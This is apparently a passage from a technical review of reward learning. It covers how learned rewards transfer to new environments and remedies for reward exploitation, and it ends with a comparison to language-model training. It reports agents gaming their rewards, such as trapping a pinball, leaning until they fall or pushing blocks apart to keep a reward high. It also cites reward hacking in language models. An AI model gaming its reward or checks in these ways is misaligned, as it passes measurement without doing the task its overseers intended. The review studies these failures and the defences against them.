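Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and some of them are right only while every action keeps its original effect. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example with three states, which can be pictured as a hall and two rooms. In the hall, pressing button *a* takes the agent to room A, and pressing *b* takes it to room B. Returning to the hall from room A earns 1, and returning from room B earns −1, so the best policy always presses *a*.

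A different reward explains this behaviour equally well. It gives 1 for pressing *a*, −1 for pressing *b* and nothing for leaving either room. This is the true reward with potential-based shaping, using potentials of 0 for the hall, 1 for room A and −1 for room B, and no discounting. Suppose somebody rewires the buttons so that *a* leads to room B. An agent trained on the true reward learns to press *b*, but one trained on the shaped reward keeps pressing *a* and loses 1 every round.

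This failure comes from attaching the value of room A to *a*, the button that used to lead there. Shaping alone does not cause it, since a reward of 1 for arriving in room A would still be correct after the rewiring.

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to avoid this. A network estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator and not from the agent:

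D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π is the agent's current policy and *f* is a learned function. Once the agent matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere, so exp(f) equals π(a | s). If *f* can depend freely on states and actions, it then equals the log of the probability that the demonstrator takes each action. This equals Lazzati and Metelli's average reward for a noisy expert, and it rewards the agent for copying the demonstrator's actions, whatever their effects in the new environment.

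To recover the goal instead, Fu and colleagues split *f* into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function *h* absorbs the shaping, and *g*, which depends only on the state, represents the goal. After training, only *g* is used as the reward in the new environment. It provably equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment has no chance events, the true reward depends only on the state, and training finds the best possible *f*.

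The proof also requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in a single step. The hall and its two rooms don't meet this requirement, because the agent is in the hall on every second step. Suppose a learned reward gives 10 in the hall, −9 in room A and −11 in room B. A round through room A still earns 1 and a round through room B earns −1, as under the true reward. But in a new environment where the agent could stand still in the hall, this reward would make it stay there for ever.

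Fu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks, with demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the researchers moved the wall to block the old path. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had to run forwards, and they shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs. The policy in the first row came from adversarial imitation, a related method that trains an agent to resemble the demonstrator but does not produce a reusable reward.

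| What the researchers transferred | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from adversarial imitation | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Learned reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Learned reward, states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, although the demonstrator had run sideways. With either the other learned reward or the copied policy, the ant did not move forward. The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward in the maze, but less than half as well for the ant.

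Leaving actions out of a reward can also make it worse in the original environment. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, an agent trained with the state-only reward scored 892, compared with 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions. The method may be unreliable too. Gleave and colleagues found that their state-only adversarial reward did badly in a maze even when they retrained an agent without changing the environment.

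### What demonstrations in several environments reveal

Demonstrations from a second environment can rule out some rewards that fit the demonstrations from the first. The table shows what the best policy would do in the hall under the true reward and the two misleading ones. "Stay" means standing still, which is possible only in the third environment.

| Reward | Original buttons | Buttons swapped | Standing still allowed |
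|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0 in the hall, 1 in room A, −1 in room B | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| 1 for pressing *a*, −1 for pressing *b* | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| 10 in the hall, −9 in room A, −11 in room B | *a* | *b* | Stay |

A learner that watches the demonstrator only in the original environment cannot tell the three rewards apart. Swapping the buttons rules out the reward for pressing *a*, because the demonstrator now presses *b*. It does not rule out the reward for being in the hall. Ruling that out requires an environment where the demonstrator could stand still and chooses not to. A designer who can choose where to collect the next demonstrations should therefore look for an environment where the remaining rewards would lead to different behaviour, because demonstrations from an environment where they all lead to the same behaviour would not help tell them apart.

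The same reasoning works for larger problems. Suppose the demonstrator is noisy in the way maximum-entropy methods assume, and the learner knows exactly how often it takes each action. The rewards that fit its behaviour in one environment are then

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V(s′))

where V can assign any number to each state and the average is over the states that the action may lead to. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 entries, and a single environment leaves 10 numbers undetermined. A second environment gives another formula of the same kind, with its own π, its own V and different next states. Since the true reward must satisfy both, setting them equal gives 40 equations with 20 unknowns. Usually the only freedom left is to add the same constant to every entry, which makes no difference if all runs have the same length. If the two environments are too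 similar, many of the equations repeat each other and more of the ambiguity remains.

Langosco and colleagues borrow the term "experimental unidentifiability" from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh for ambiguity that a suitable new environment could resolve. They compare it to the problem in CoinRun, where the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end. Moving the coin in a few training levels gave the agent information that could distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level.

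The argument assumes that the demonstrator understands each environment and acts well in it. If the demonstrator pressed *a* out of habit after the swap, the learner would rule out the true reward and keep the misleading one. Changing the environment can therefore make human demonstrations less reliable just when they would be most informative.

### How copied policies cope with one change at a time

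The ant and maze experiments tested only one or two large changes, and the goals were simple. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) uses eight tasks to find out which changes cause failures. A simulated robot with a gripper moves coloured blocks around a flat workspace. In one task, it has to push every block that matches the colour of a marked region into that region. In another, it has to line up all the blocks. For each task, people gave 10 demonstrations from a single starting arrangement, chosen so that a human observer could work out the goal.

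The researchers trained policies on these demonstrations and ran them in altered versions of the task without further training. A perfect run scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0. For each change, the table shows the average score over all the tasks that allow it.

| Version of the task | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Positions shifted by up to 5% of their range | 0.56 | 0.69 |
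| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |

These scores measure how policies performed, so they don't show whether a reward learned from the same demonstrations would have transferred. Adversarial imitation trains a network to recognise the demonstrator's behaviour, but Toyer and colleagues did not use that network to train a new agent in the altered tasks.

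In some tasks the robot had learned only a movement, driving forward in a similar arc wherever it started, even if the blocks had moved. Changes of colour caused more trouble than changes of shape. The robot often froze or went the wrong way when a block was an unfamiliar colour, even in tasks where colour was irrelevant.

Common remedies had limited effects. By default, the researchers randomly shifted, rotated and recoloured the training images. Without these alterations, the cloned policy's score on slightly shifted positions fell from 0.56 to 0.37, but its score on new layouts hardly changed, from 0.14 to 0.12. Training a single network on all the tasks at once often had no effect or lowered scores. It reduced the cloned policy's score on new colours from 0.39 to 0.30, possibly because the network was relying on colour to identify the task.

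Centring the image on the robot helped in one respect. Policies for driving into a marked region tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. With a fixed view of the whole workspace, the robot often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner. For comparison, Toyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which 14-month-old infants imitated actions they had seen performed on objects, even when the objects had a different colour or shape or the room looked different.

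### Rewards that fit only the demonstrated states

A reward that depends only on states can still fail to transfer if the demonstrations cover too few of them. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task in which a point has to reach the centre of a flat area. Four demonstrations approach the centre from different directions and together form an X. A useful reward would rise steadily towards the centre from everywhere. Maximum-entropy methods, including the adversarial method, instead learned a high reward along the X and a low, nearly uniform one elsewhere. Such a reward separates the demonstrator's behaviour from other behaviour, as the training objective requires, but it gives an agent that starts away from the X no indication of which way to go.

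Their own method judges a reward by the behaviour it produces:

1. Let the agent practise briefly with the current reward.
2. Measure how far the agent's actions differ from the demonstrator's in the demonstrated states.
3. Work out how a small change in the reward would have changed the agent's policy, and adjust the reward so that the policy would have matched the demonstrator better.
4. Repeat with the new reward.

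The second step uses the same kind of error as behavioural cloning, hence the method's name, but uses it to correct the reward instead of the policy. The agent explores while it practises, so the reward has to guide it in states that appear in none of the demonstrations. In the point task, the learned reward formed a smooth hill with its top near the centre.

Szot and colleagues then trained new agents from starting positions that did not overlap with the original ones. The average squared distance from the goal at the end of a run was 0.04 with the BC-IRL reward and 0.53 with the adversarial reward. The adversarial reward was still highest at the goal, where all four arms of the X meet, and an agent using it got within 0.08 after three times as much training. The reward had mainly made the goal harder to find. A test with a fixed amount of training cannot distinguish that problem from a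 reward that is highest in the wrong place.

In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a goal that changed with each attempt. In the 100 demonstrations, the goals lay within a cube with 20 cm sides. The researchers then drew goals from larger cubes. They tested the reward by freezing it and training a new agent on it, and they tested the original policy by running it without further training. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

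| Side of the cube | New agent, BC-IRL reward | New agent, adversarial reward | Original adversarial policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

The largest cube has about 21 times the volume of the original. When goals were drawn from it, the adversarial reward was no more useful than the policy trained alongside it, so transferring a reward isn't always better than transferring a policy. At 40 cm, both rewards gave much better results than the policies, partly because the new agents trained in the new setting and the transferred policies did not.

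The adversarial reward's failure is consistent with Fu and colleagues' theory, even though this version of the reward also depended only on states. The theory assumes that the learner finds a reward that fits perfectly in every state, but a hundred demonstrations in a small cube give the learner little information about the rest of the room.

### Reusing rewards with new objects

Recent work tries to build in what should stay the same when a robot meets new objects. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the purpose of the demonstrations. Suppose somebody shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush in a bag, and the robot later finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a washing-up brush. If the purpose was to pack art supplies, the robot should choose the clay, even though the toothbrush has a similar name to the paintbrush and the washing-up brush looks similar.

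The method first learns a reward from demonstrations by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and freezes it. A language model, GPT-4o, compares the demonstrations with ordinary runs in the same scenes and describes the person's purpose in a phrase. When a new object appears, the language model decides whether it is relevant to that purpose. If so, the method replaces it in the robot's description of the scene with the matching object from training. Otherwise it treats the object as a distraction. The new reward is therefore

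R_new(run) = R(run with familiar objects substituted)

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks, with more than 50 objects divided between training and testing. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance or by name, or that asked the language model to match them without telling it the purpose. For each scene, they used 250 pairs of runs to measure how often the reward gave a higher score to the run a person would prefer. GIFT's success rate was 20% higher than the next best method's on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% higher on placing a mug and sweeping away from a spill.

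These tests measured how well the reward compares given runs. The researchers did not train an agent to maximise it, so they did not test whether an agent would find behaviour that the reward overrates. On a real arm, they scored sets of four possible runs, which also leaves little room for exploitation. The method relies on the language model describing the purpose at the right level of generality. If the model described it as gathering painting supplies, the robot would leave the clay behind. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this level can vary unpredictably and that their method does not yet abstain when uncertainty is high.

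### Reusing rewards with new positions and camera views

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, trained agents on transferred rewards, including on a real robot. Their method, FLORA, learns a measure of progress from five demonstrations. It tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects in three dimensions, and describes their movement relative to the objects instead of the camera. A language model then writes short programs that estimate task progress from these movements. A separate search tunes the numbers in each program, and the language model revises the best programs.

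FLORA uses this estimate as a potential Φ and adds it to a signal that is 1 for success and 0 otherwise:

reward = success + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + milestone bonus

Because the potential applies to the state the robot actually reaches, the shaping, like a reward for arriving in room A, stays harmless when actions have different effects. The milestone bonus is also a shaping term, and it records the furthest stage reached, so an agent that drops an object at the last moment still gets credit for having lifted it. Xu and colleagues prove that these additions never change which policy is best. However, a poor estimate of progress can slow learning, and the proof does not rule out a faulty success signal. In the real-robot experiments, a classifier supplied that signal, so an agent could still learn to exploit the classifier's errors.

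In the main transfer test, a real robot arm had to open a box. The researchers froze the reward learned from the original set-up and trained the robot for 30 minutes in each new set-up. They compared FLORA with ReWiND, a reward model trained on the same demonstrations plus a large collection of robot recordings. The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded.

| Change from the demonstrations | FLORA | ReWiND |
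|---|---|---|
| Positions shifted by 5 cm each way | 20 | 10 |
| Positions shifted by 10 cm each way | 19 | 0 |
| Camera moved by nearly 45 degrees | 15 | 2 |
| A different box | 18 | 0 |
| Another different box | 17 | 0 |

With only the success signal, the robot never succeeded in any of the new versions. ReWiND could learn the task in the original set-up, where it reached 20 successes out of 20 after 40 minutes, although it learned more slowly than FLORA. But a shift of 10 cm was enough to make the same reward useless within the time allowed.

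FLORA's learned reward transfers better when the demonstrations are more varied. In a simulated lever-pulling task, Xu and colleagues measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of runs of different quality matched the ranking from the simulator's own reward, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. When the five demonstrations covered the full range of positions, agreement was 0.88 in the original environment and 0.92 after the objects and gripper were moved further away. The corresponding scores were 0.92 and 0.71 for demonstrations covering half the range, and 0.89 and 0.17 for an eighth of it. A test in the original environment alone would have shown almost no difference between the reward that transferred well and the one that barely transferred.

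The quality of the demonstrations had a similar effect. With three clumsy demonstrations and two good ones, agreement after the move was still 0.93, but when all five were clumsy it fell to 0.13. The program's restricted form also seems to matter. A neural network trained on the same movements tracked progress through successful runs slightly better than the program did, but was worse at ranking failed runs below successful ones. Across eight simulated tasks, the network's agreement with the simulator's ranking was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program.

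The method suits tasks that proceed in one direction. If a peg jams in a hole, the robot has to pull it back before trying again, and FLORA's progress estimate discourages that. The best policy under the full reward still includes pulling back, but an agent may take a long time to discover it. Tasks whose steps can be done in several orders, such as attaching the four legs of a table, pose a similar problem if all the demonstrations use the same order.

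### General reward models for robots

Another approach is to train one reward model on so many tasks and scenes that few new environments are entirely unfamiliar. RoboReward and Robometer, both from 2026, learn from large collections of successful and failed robot runs. The failures are useful because successful demonstrations alone provide little information about how to score a failed run.

Xu and colleagues accept that these models distinguish success from failure well on tasks like those in their training data, but object that the models need further training on each new task before use, which can take eight hours on a single graphics processor. FLORA's own search also takes one to eight hours per task, but its result then works for new versions of that task without retraining. Xu and colleagues also point out that RoboReward gives rewards in discrete steps, which provide less guidance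 than a continuous score during delicate contact with an object.

Xu and colleagues did not test either model, so their results do not show whether FLORA transfers better than a general reward model. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, training on Robometer also led the robot to open the wrong drawer more often, which suggests that a broadly trained reward model still needs to be tested on the particular task.

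## What reduces the exploitation of learned rewards?

When tests show that an agent exploits a learned reward, designers can keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, lower the scores of unfamiliar behaviour, or correct the reward itself. Each approach depends on something that may be missing, such as good human behaviour for the agent to stay close to or a judge who can see the fault.

### Penalising departures from a reference policy

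A common remedy, especially for language models, is to train the agent to maximise

learned return of π − β × distance between π and the reference policy

One way to reduce exploitation is to penalise the learned policy for moving away from a reference policy that the designers already trust, often because it imitates people. The distance is usually the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model's scores are more reliable for behaviour close to the reference policy, because the model was usually trained on similar behaviour.

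For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty gives each option a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β), the formula in Luo and colleagues' check. Suppose that ordinary behaviour has a learned reward of 1, and that the reference policy uses a worthless exploit with a learned reward of 10 once in a million tries. The agent then uses the exploit 0.8% of the time if β is 1, and 98.5% of the time if β is 0.5. How strong the penalty must be depends on how much the reward model overrates the exploit, which the designers don't know.

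The penalty also needs a good reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* explains that if the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the agent performing poorly and a weak one lets it exploit the reward. The paper tested penalties on four tasks with weak reference policies. Correcting the reward worked better than the penalties, even though for most tasks the researchers used the true reward to choose the best type and strength of penalty, which a real designer could not do.

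Some of these penalties compared how often the two policies visit each state, an approach from *Correlated Proxies*. This often works better than comparing actions alone, because two policies that act almost identically at every step can still end up in different states.

### Quantilisation

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how often an agent can use an exploit, however much the reward overrates it. It works as follows:

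1. Start from a distribution of behaviour similar to people's.
2. Rank the behaviours by the reward the agent has been given.
3. Pick at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative frequencies that the behaviours have among people.

Setting q to 1 gives plain imitation. As q approaches 0, the agent chooses the highest-scoring thing that people ever do.

The guarantee follows from the third step. Let D(a) be the probability of behaviour *a* under imitation. The behaviours in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1. Everything below the cut-off gets a probability of 0, and a behaviour that straddles it keeps only part of its share. The quantiliser's probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

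Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If q is 10%, an outcome with a 0.1% chance under imitation has at most a 1% chance under quantilisation, however high its score from the reward model. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because an outcome with probability p appears among n answers with probability at most np.

The same inequality limits the average harm. If c(a) is a cost that the reward leaves out, and is never negative, then

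Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

If imitation causes an average hidden harm of 0.2, a quantiliser with q at 10% causes at most 2 on average. It is therefore certain to beat imitation only if it raises the average given reward by more than 1.8.

In tasks with many steps, these limits hold if the agent quantilises over whole policies. If it instead picked separately from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, it could make a particular run up to 10 billion times more likely.

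### When imitation or optimisation is better

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which strategy has the best worst-case guarantee. Carey assumes that the demonstrations are adequate, meaning that whatever the given reward leaves out is not too bad on average when people do the task. The answer then depends on how the given reward can be wrong:

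- If it may overrate behaviour by any amount but can underrate it only by a limited amount, quantilisation has the best guarantee.
- If it may underrate behaviour by any amount but can overrate it only by a limited amount, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has the best guarantee. An optimiser loses at most the largest possible overestimate.
- If neither kind of error has a limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

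To see why quantilisation fails in the last case, suppose that drivers sometimes overtake dangerously but also stop for pedestrians, and that the given reward measures only speed. The unmeasured good and harm may balance out across all their driving, but a quantiliser that keeps only the fastest tenth of their runs will keep the dangerous overtaking without the stops for pedestrians.

Carey tested quantilisation by changing the rewards in three standard environments. The quantilisers were policies cloned from the best-scoring human recordings.

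| Task | Reward given to the agent | True reward | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Agents that optimised the given reward gamed it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing, the one-legged robot in Hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilisers earned more true reward than these agents in each task. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q at 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, although Carey describes quantilisation as outperforming the baselines.

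The theory did not predict this pattern. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for the guarantee, because its game score can overstate the quality of a run but never understate it. The method worked in Hopper because the human runs with more forward lean also tended to be better. A small q also leaves little training data, since the top 1% of the Video Pinball recordings is about four games. The guarantee applies only to an exact quantiliser, but a policy cloned from a few recordings has copying errors.

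### Cautious reward models

Another remedy changes the scores instead of restricting the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method often shortened to RLHF, gives the general form:

cautious reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

Here λ sets the degree of caution. Uncertainty is hard to measure because an ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no indication of how reliable it is.

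One approach is to train several reward models and see whether they agree. Averaging five of them had already helped in McKinney and colleagues' two-room task. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging and two more cautious rules all come from one formula:

cautious reward = − β log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over the models' scores *r*, and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The formula gives the ordinary average when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. In between, it is roughly the average of the scores minus their variance divided by 2β.

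Suppose three models score one answer 2, 2 and −1, and all score another 0.8. The first answer has the higher average, 1, but with β at 1 its cautious reward is only about 0, so the agent prefers the second answer, whose scores agree.

However, agreement among models does not expose an error they all share. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so they use its prediction error as the measure of uncertainty.

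They tested this on reasoning problems. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote 512 answers to each problem, and the method picked one. The table shows the percentage of correct picks. The small network had trained only on answers to the school maths problems.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
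| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

When answers were selected using the reward model alone, accuracy on school maths peaked at 79.3%, then fell as the number of answers to choose from grew. The cautious version peaked at 82.6% and had lost only 1.5 points at 512 answers. On the two harder sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking answer. Caution can therefore limit the damage from a bad reward model, but it doesn't make the model's scores useful.

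Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. With caution applied, it fell to 996th place, probably because typical answers had that line. The choice of features also mattered. When Yu and colleagues had the small network predict the outputs of a random network instead of those features, accuracy at 512 answers was 74.9% rather than 81.0%, at the same degree of caution.

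Other recent methods define uncertainty differently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose features are unusual for the initial language model, and shows that this amounts to pessimism about uncertain rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also reduces the reward where people's preferences are uncertain. All of these methods can penalise behaviour that is unusual because it is exceptionally good, as AlphaGo's move 37 was.

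### Asking about behaviour before the agent tries it

A reward model can also learn about an exploit before any agent uses it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization):

1. Train a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, so that a computer can generate imaginary runs.
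2. Search for imaginary runs that would be informative to label.
3. Ask a person to label them, and retrain the reward models.
4. Repeat until the person is satisfied, then let an agent act in the real environment.

The search looks for four kinds of run: those on which several reward models disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like the runs already labelled. Searching for the highest predicted reward is the most direct defence against exploitation, because the search maximises predicted reward as an agent would, and a person sees the result first. For the feeding robot, this search might have produced a clip of the spoon moving past the patient's head.

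Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated judges on a task in which an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The agent started near the goal in training but on the far side of the trap in the test. Reward models trained only on real runs in the training environment had almost no data about the trap, and agents using them fell into it 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered one.

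The judge also has to be able to understand the imaginary runs. In the trap task, the method depended on showing positions that the agent could not easily have reached in training, but in a car-racing game, it worked best when the runs stayed realistic.

### What it costs in human time

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. Labelling the imaginary runs took another 10 hours. A contractor watched short clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was.

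The resulting agent collected two apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, collected all three but fell off more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining ones were all mistakes contractors made while exploring. People supplied only part of the reward. Their curves measured closeness to an apple, so the researchers added a handwritten bonus for eating it.

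In a second version, two movable blocks transmitted the ordinary agent's reward, which depended on the distance between them. That agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward permanently high and barely did the task. The ReQueST agent, which learned from people's curves instead, was the only agent that could collect apples, though it sometimes touched the blocks.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method needs people who can explore safely, which would be difficult with a helicopter. It also helps if there is some warning before a situation becomes unsafe. A person can mark a step towards a cliff edge as bad, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. Most importantly, the person judging the behaviour has to recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

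Asking people for feedback throughout training has the same requirement, and they must keep giving it for as long as the agent keeps changing. Continued feedback prevented lasting exploitation in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games, but 50 rounds of it did not solve the problem for Tien and colleagues' agents.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from a reward that somebody wrote by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat that reward as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as a definition of it. Their key assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

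P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(b × true return of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

The constant b measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer writes a reward that favours short routes and dirt paths, but leaves out lava because the training map has none. Suppose the candidate rewards for stepping on lava are 1, 0 and −10. All three produce the same behaviour on the training map, so the written reward provides no evidence about which is right. A robot that takes the reward literally crosses any lava on the shortest route. Their robot plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, here −10, and goes round the lava.

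The same reasoning can prevent specification gaming. In another version of the experiment, the robot had two sensors for identifying the target, and they always agreed in training. On the test map, some squares registered as the target on only one sensor. The written reward relied on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

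The method also avoided lava when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target and the written reward used those labels. The written reward was then no longer a weighted sum of the sensor readings, so it was harder to infer which rewards were plausible. *Inverse Reward Design* considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and the true reward has to be among the candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates can include rewards the designer could not have chosen to write.

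Planning for the worst case can also make a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one, and they suggest asking the designer in such cases. A more basic limit is that the method assumes the written reward works in training. The boat's reward failed in the game it was written for, so a learner that made this assumption would take the circling as evidence of what the designers wanted.

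### Repairing a written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* drops that assumption. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and learns a correction:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and a judge compares its runs with those of a reference policy. A neural network then learns *g*, a correction to the written reward, from all the comparisons so far. Training keeps *g* close to zero where the written reward agrees with the judge. Where they disagree, *g* lowers the worse run's reward instead of raising the better run's. These restrictions weaken as evidence accumulates.

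The table shows why the direction matters. The agent can choose one of four options, and the reference policy always chooses B.

| Option | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

The agent begins with A, and the judge prefers B. Lowering A's reward below B's leads the agent to D, the best option, after a single comparison. Raising B's reward above 4 would also match the judge's preference, but the agent would then settle for B. The method can still stop too early. If C were truly worth 5, the judge would prefer D to B, the written reward would also rank D above B, and the agent might never try C.

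The researchers tested the method on four tasks with faulty rewards, using simulated judges whose answers followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Pandemic | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns, so they stay strict when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | 1,521 |
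| Tomato watering | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

The repaired rewards produced agents that outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. Repair and four alternative methods were each run nine times. In every task except traffic, repair did significantly better than each alternative in at least one round, and no alternative did significantly better than repair once the comparisons had begun. One alternative learned a reward from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, it rewarded the agent for every visit to a tomato, watered or not, so the agent stayed at one tomato.

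The reference policy mattered less for repair than for a penalty, because repair only uses it to supply runs for comparison. A randomly initialised policy worked about as well. But the written reward has to contain some useful information. When a random network replaced it in the tomato task, repair did not reach near-optimal performance. The comparisons could also take a lot of human time. At a minute each, one round of the pandemic task would take a person about 104 hours.

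The researchers also trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than agents had been trained during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the new agents did as well or better. In the glucose task, a new agent did nearly as well as possible at first but eventually got worse. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible, but it means the repaired reward is dependable only up to roughly the amount of optimisation that produced it.

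### Which error does each remedy leave?

| Remedy | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | A good reference policy | The agent uses a rare exploit with a very high score |
| Quantilisation | Human-like behaviour that is rarely harmful | The agent repeats harm that is common among people |
| Cautious reward model | A sample of typical behaviour, or several reward models | The reward is wrong about familiar behaviour |
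| ReQueST | Safe exploration, a realistic environment model and a judge | The judge misses the fault |
| Inverse reward design | A written reward that works in training | The fault already affects behaviour in training |
| Reward repair | An informative written reward and many comparisons | The judge is wrong, or a new agent trains for longer |

When the problem is missing data, ReQueST can collect it if a judge is available, and a cautious reward model can at least keep the agent away from situations the data doesn't cover. Neither helps much when the judge is biased. A judge who mistakes the hovering robot hand for a grasp would approve the same clip in ReQueST and in reward repair. A cautious reward model trained on that judge's answers would probably reward hovering too. Quantilisation would not correct the reward, but it would limit how often the agent hovered if people controlling the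 hand rarely did.

When people themselves take a harmful shortcut, feedback from a judge who can recognise it is more useful than keeping the agent close to human behaviour. If people take the shortcut in 5% of runs and the reward favours it, a quantiliser with q = 10% can take it in up to 50%. A penalty for departing from human behaviour would not discourage the shortcut much, and neither would a cautious reward model, because the shortcut is familiar. With the judge's feedback, ReQueST and reward repair can lower the shortcut's reward even though people often take it.

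## Do language models show the same failures?

A language model chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the token is the action. Developers train these models in three ways, each of which corresponds to a method for teaching other agents.

| Training | Where the signal comes from | Counterpart | Typical fault |
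|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text and written examples | What somebody wrote next | Behavioural cloning | Repeating the writers' errors |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | A reward model fitted to people's judgements of answers | Preference comparisons | Pleasing the judge |
| Reinforcement learning on automatic checks | Software tests or answer keys | A reward written by hand | Passing the check without doing the task |

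The first stage, pretraining, minimises the log loss on recorded text, just as cloning does on recorded actions. Developers later train the model on human judgements, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Automatic checks then replace those judgements, so developers face the same problem as the designers of the boat's reward. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers have begun to encounter reward hacking as they use more reinforcement learning to teach models complex tasks such as software development.

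### Copied falsehoods

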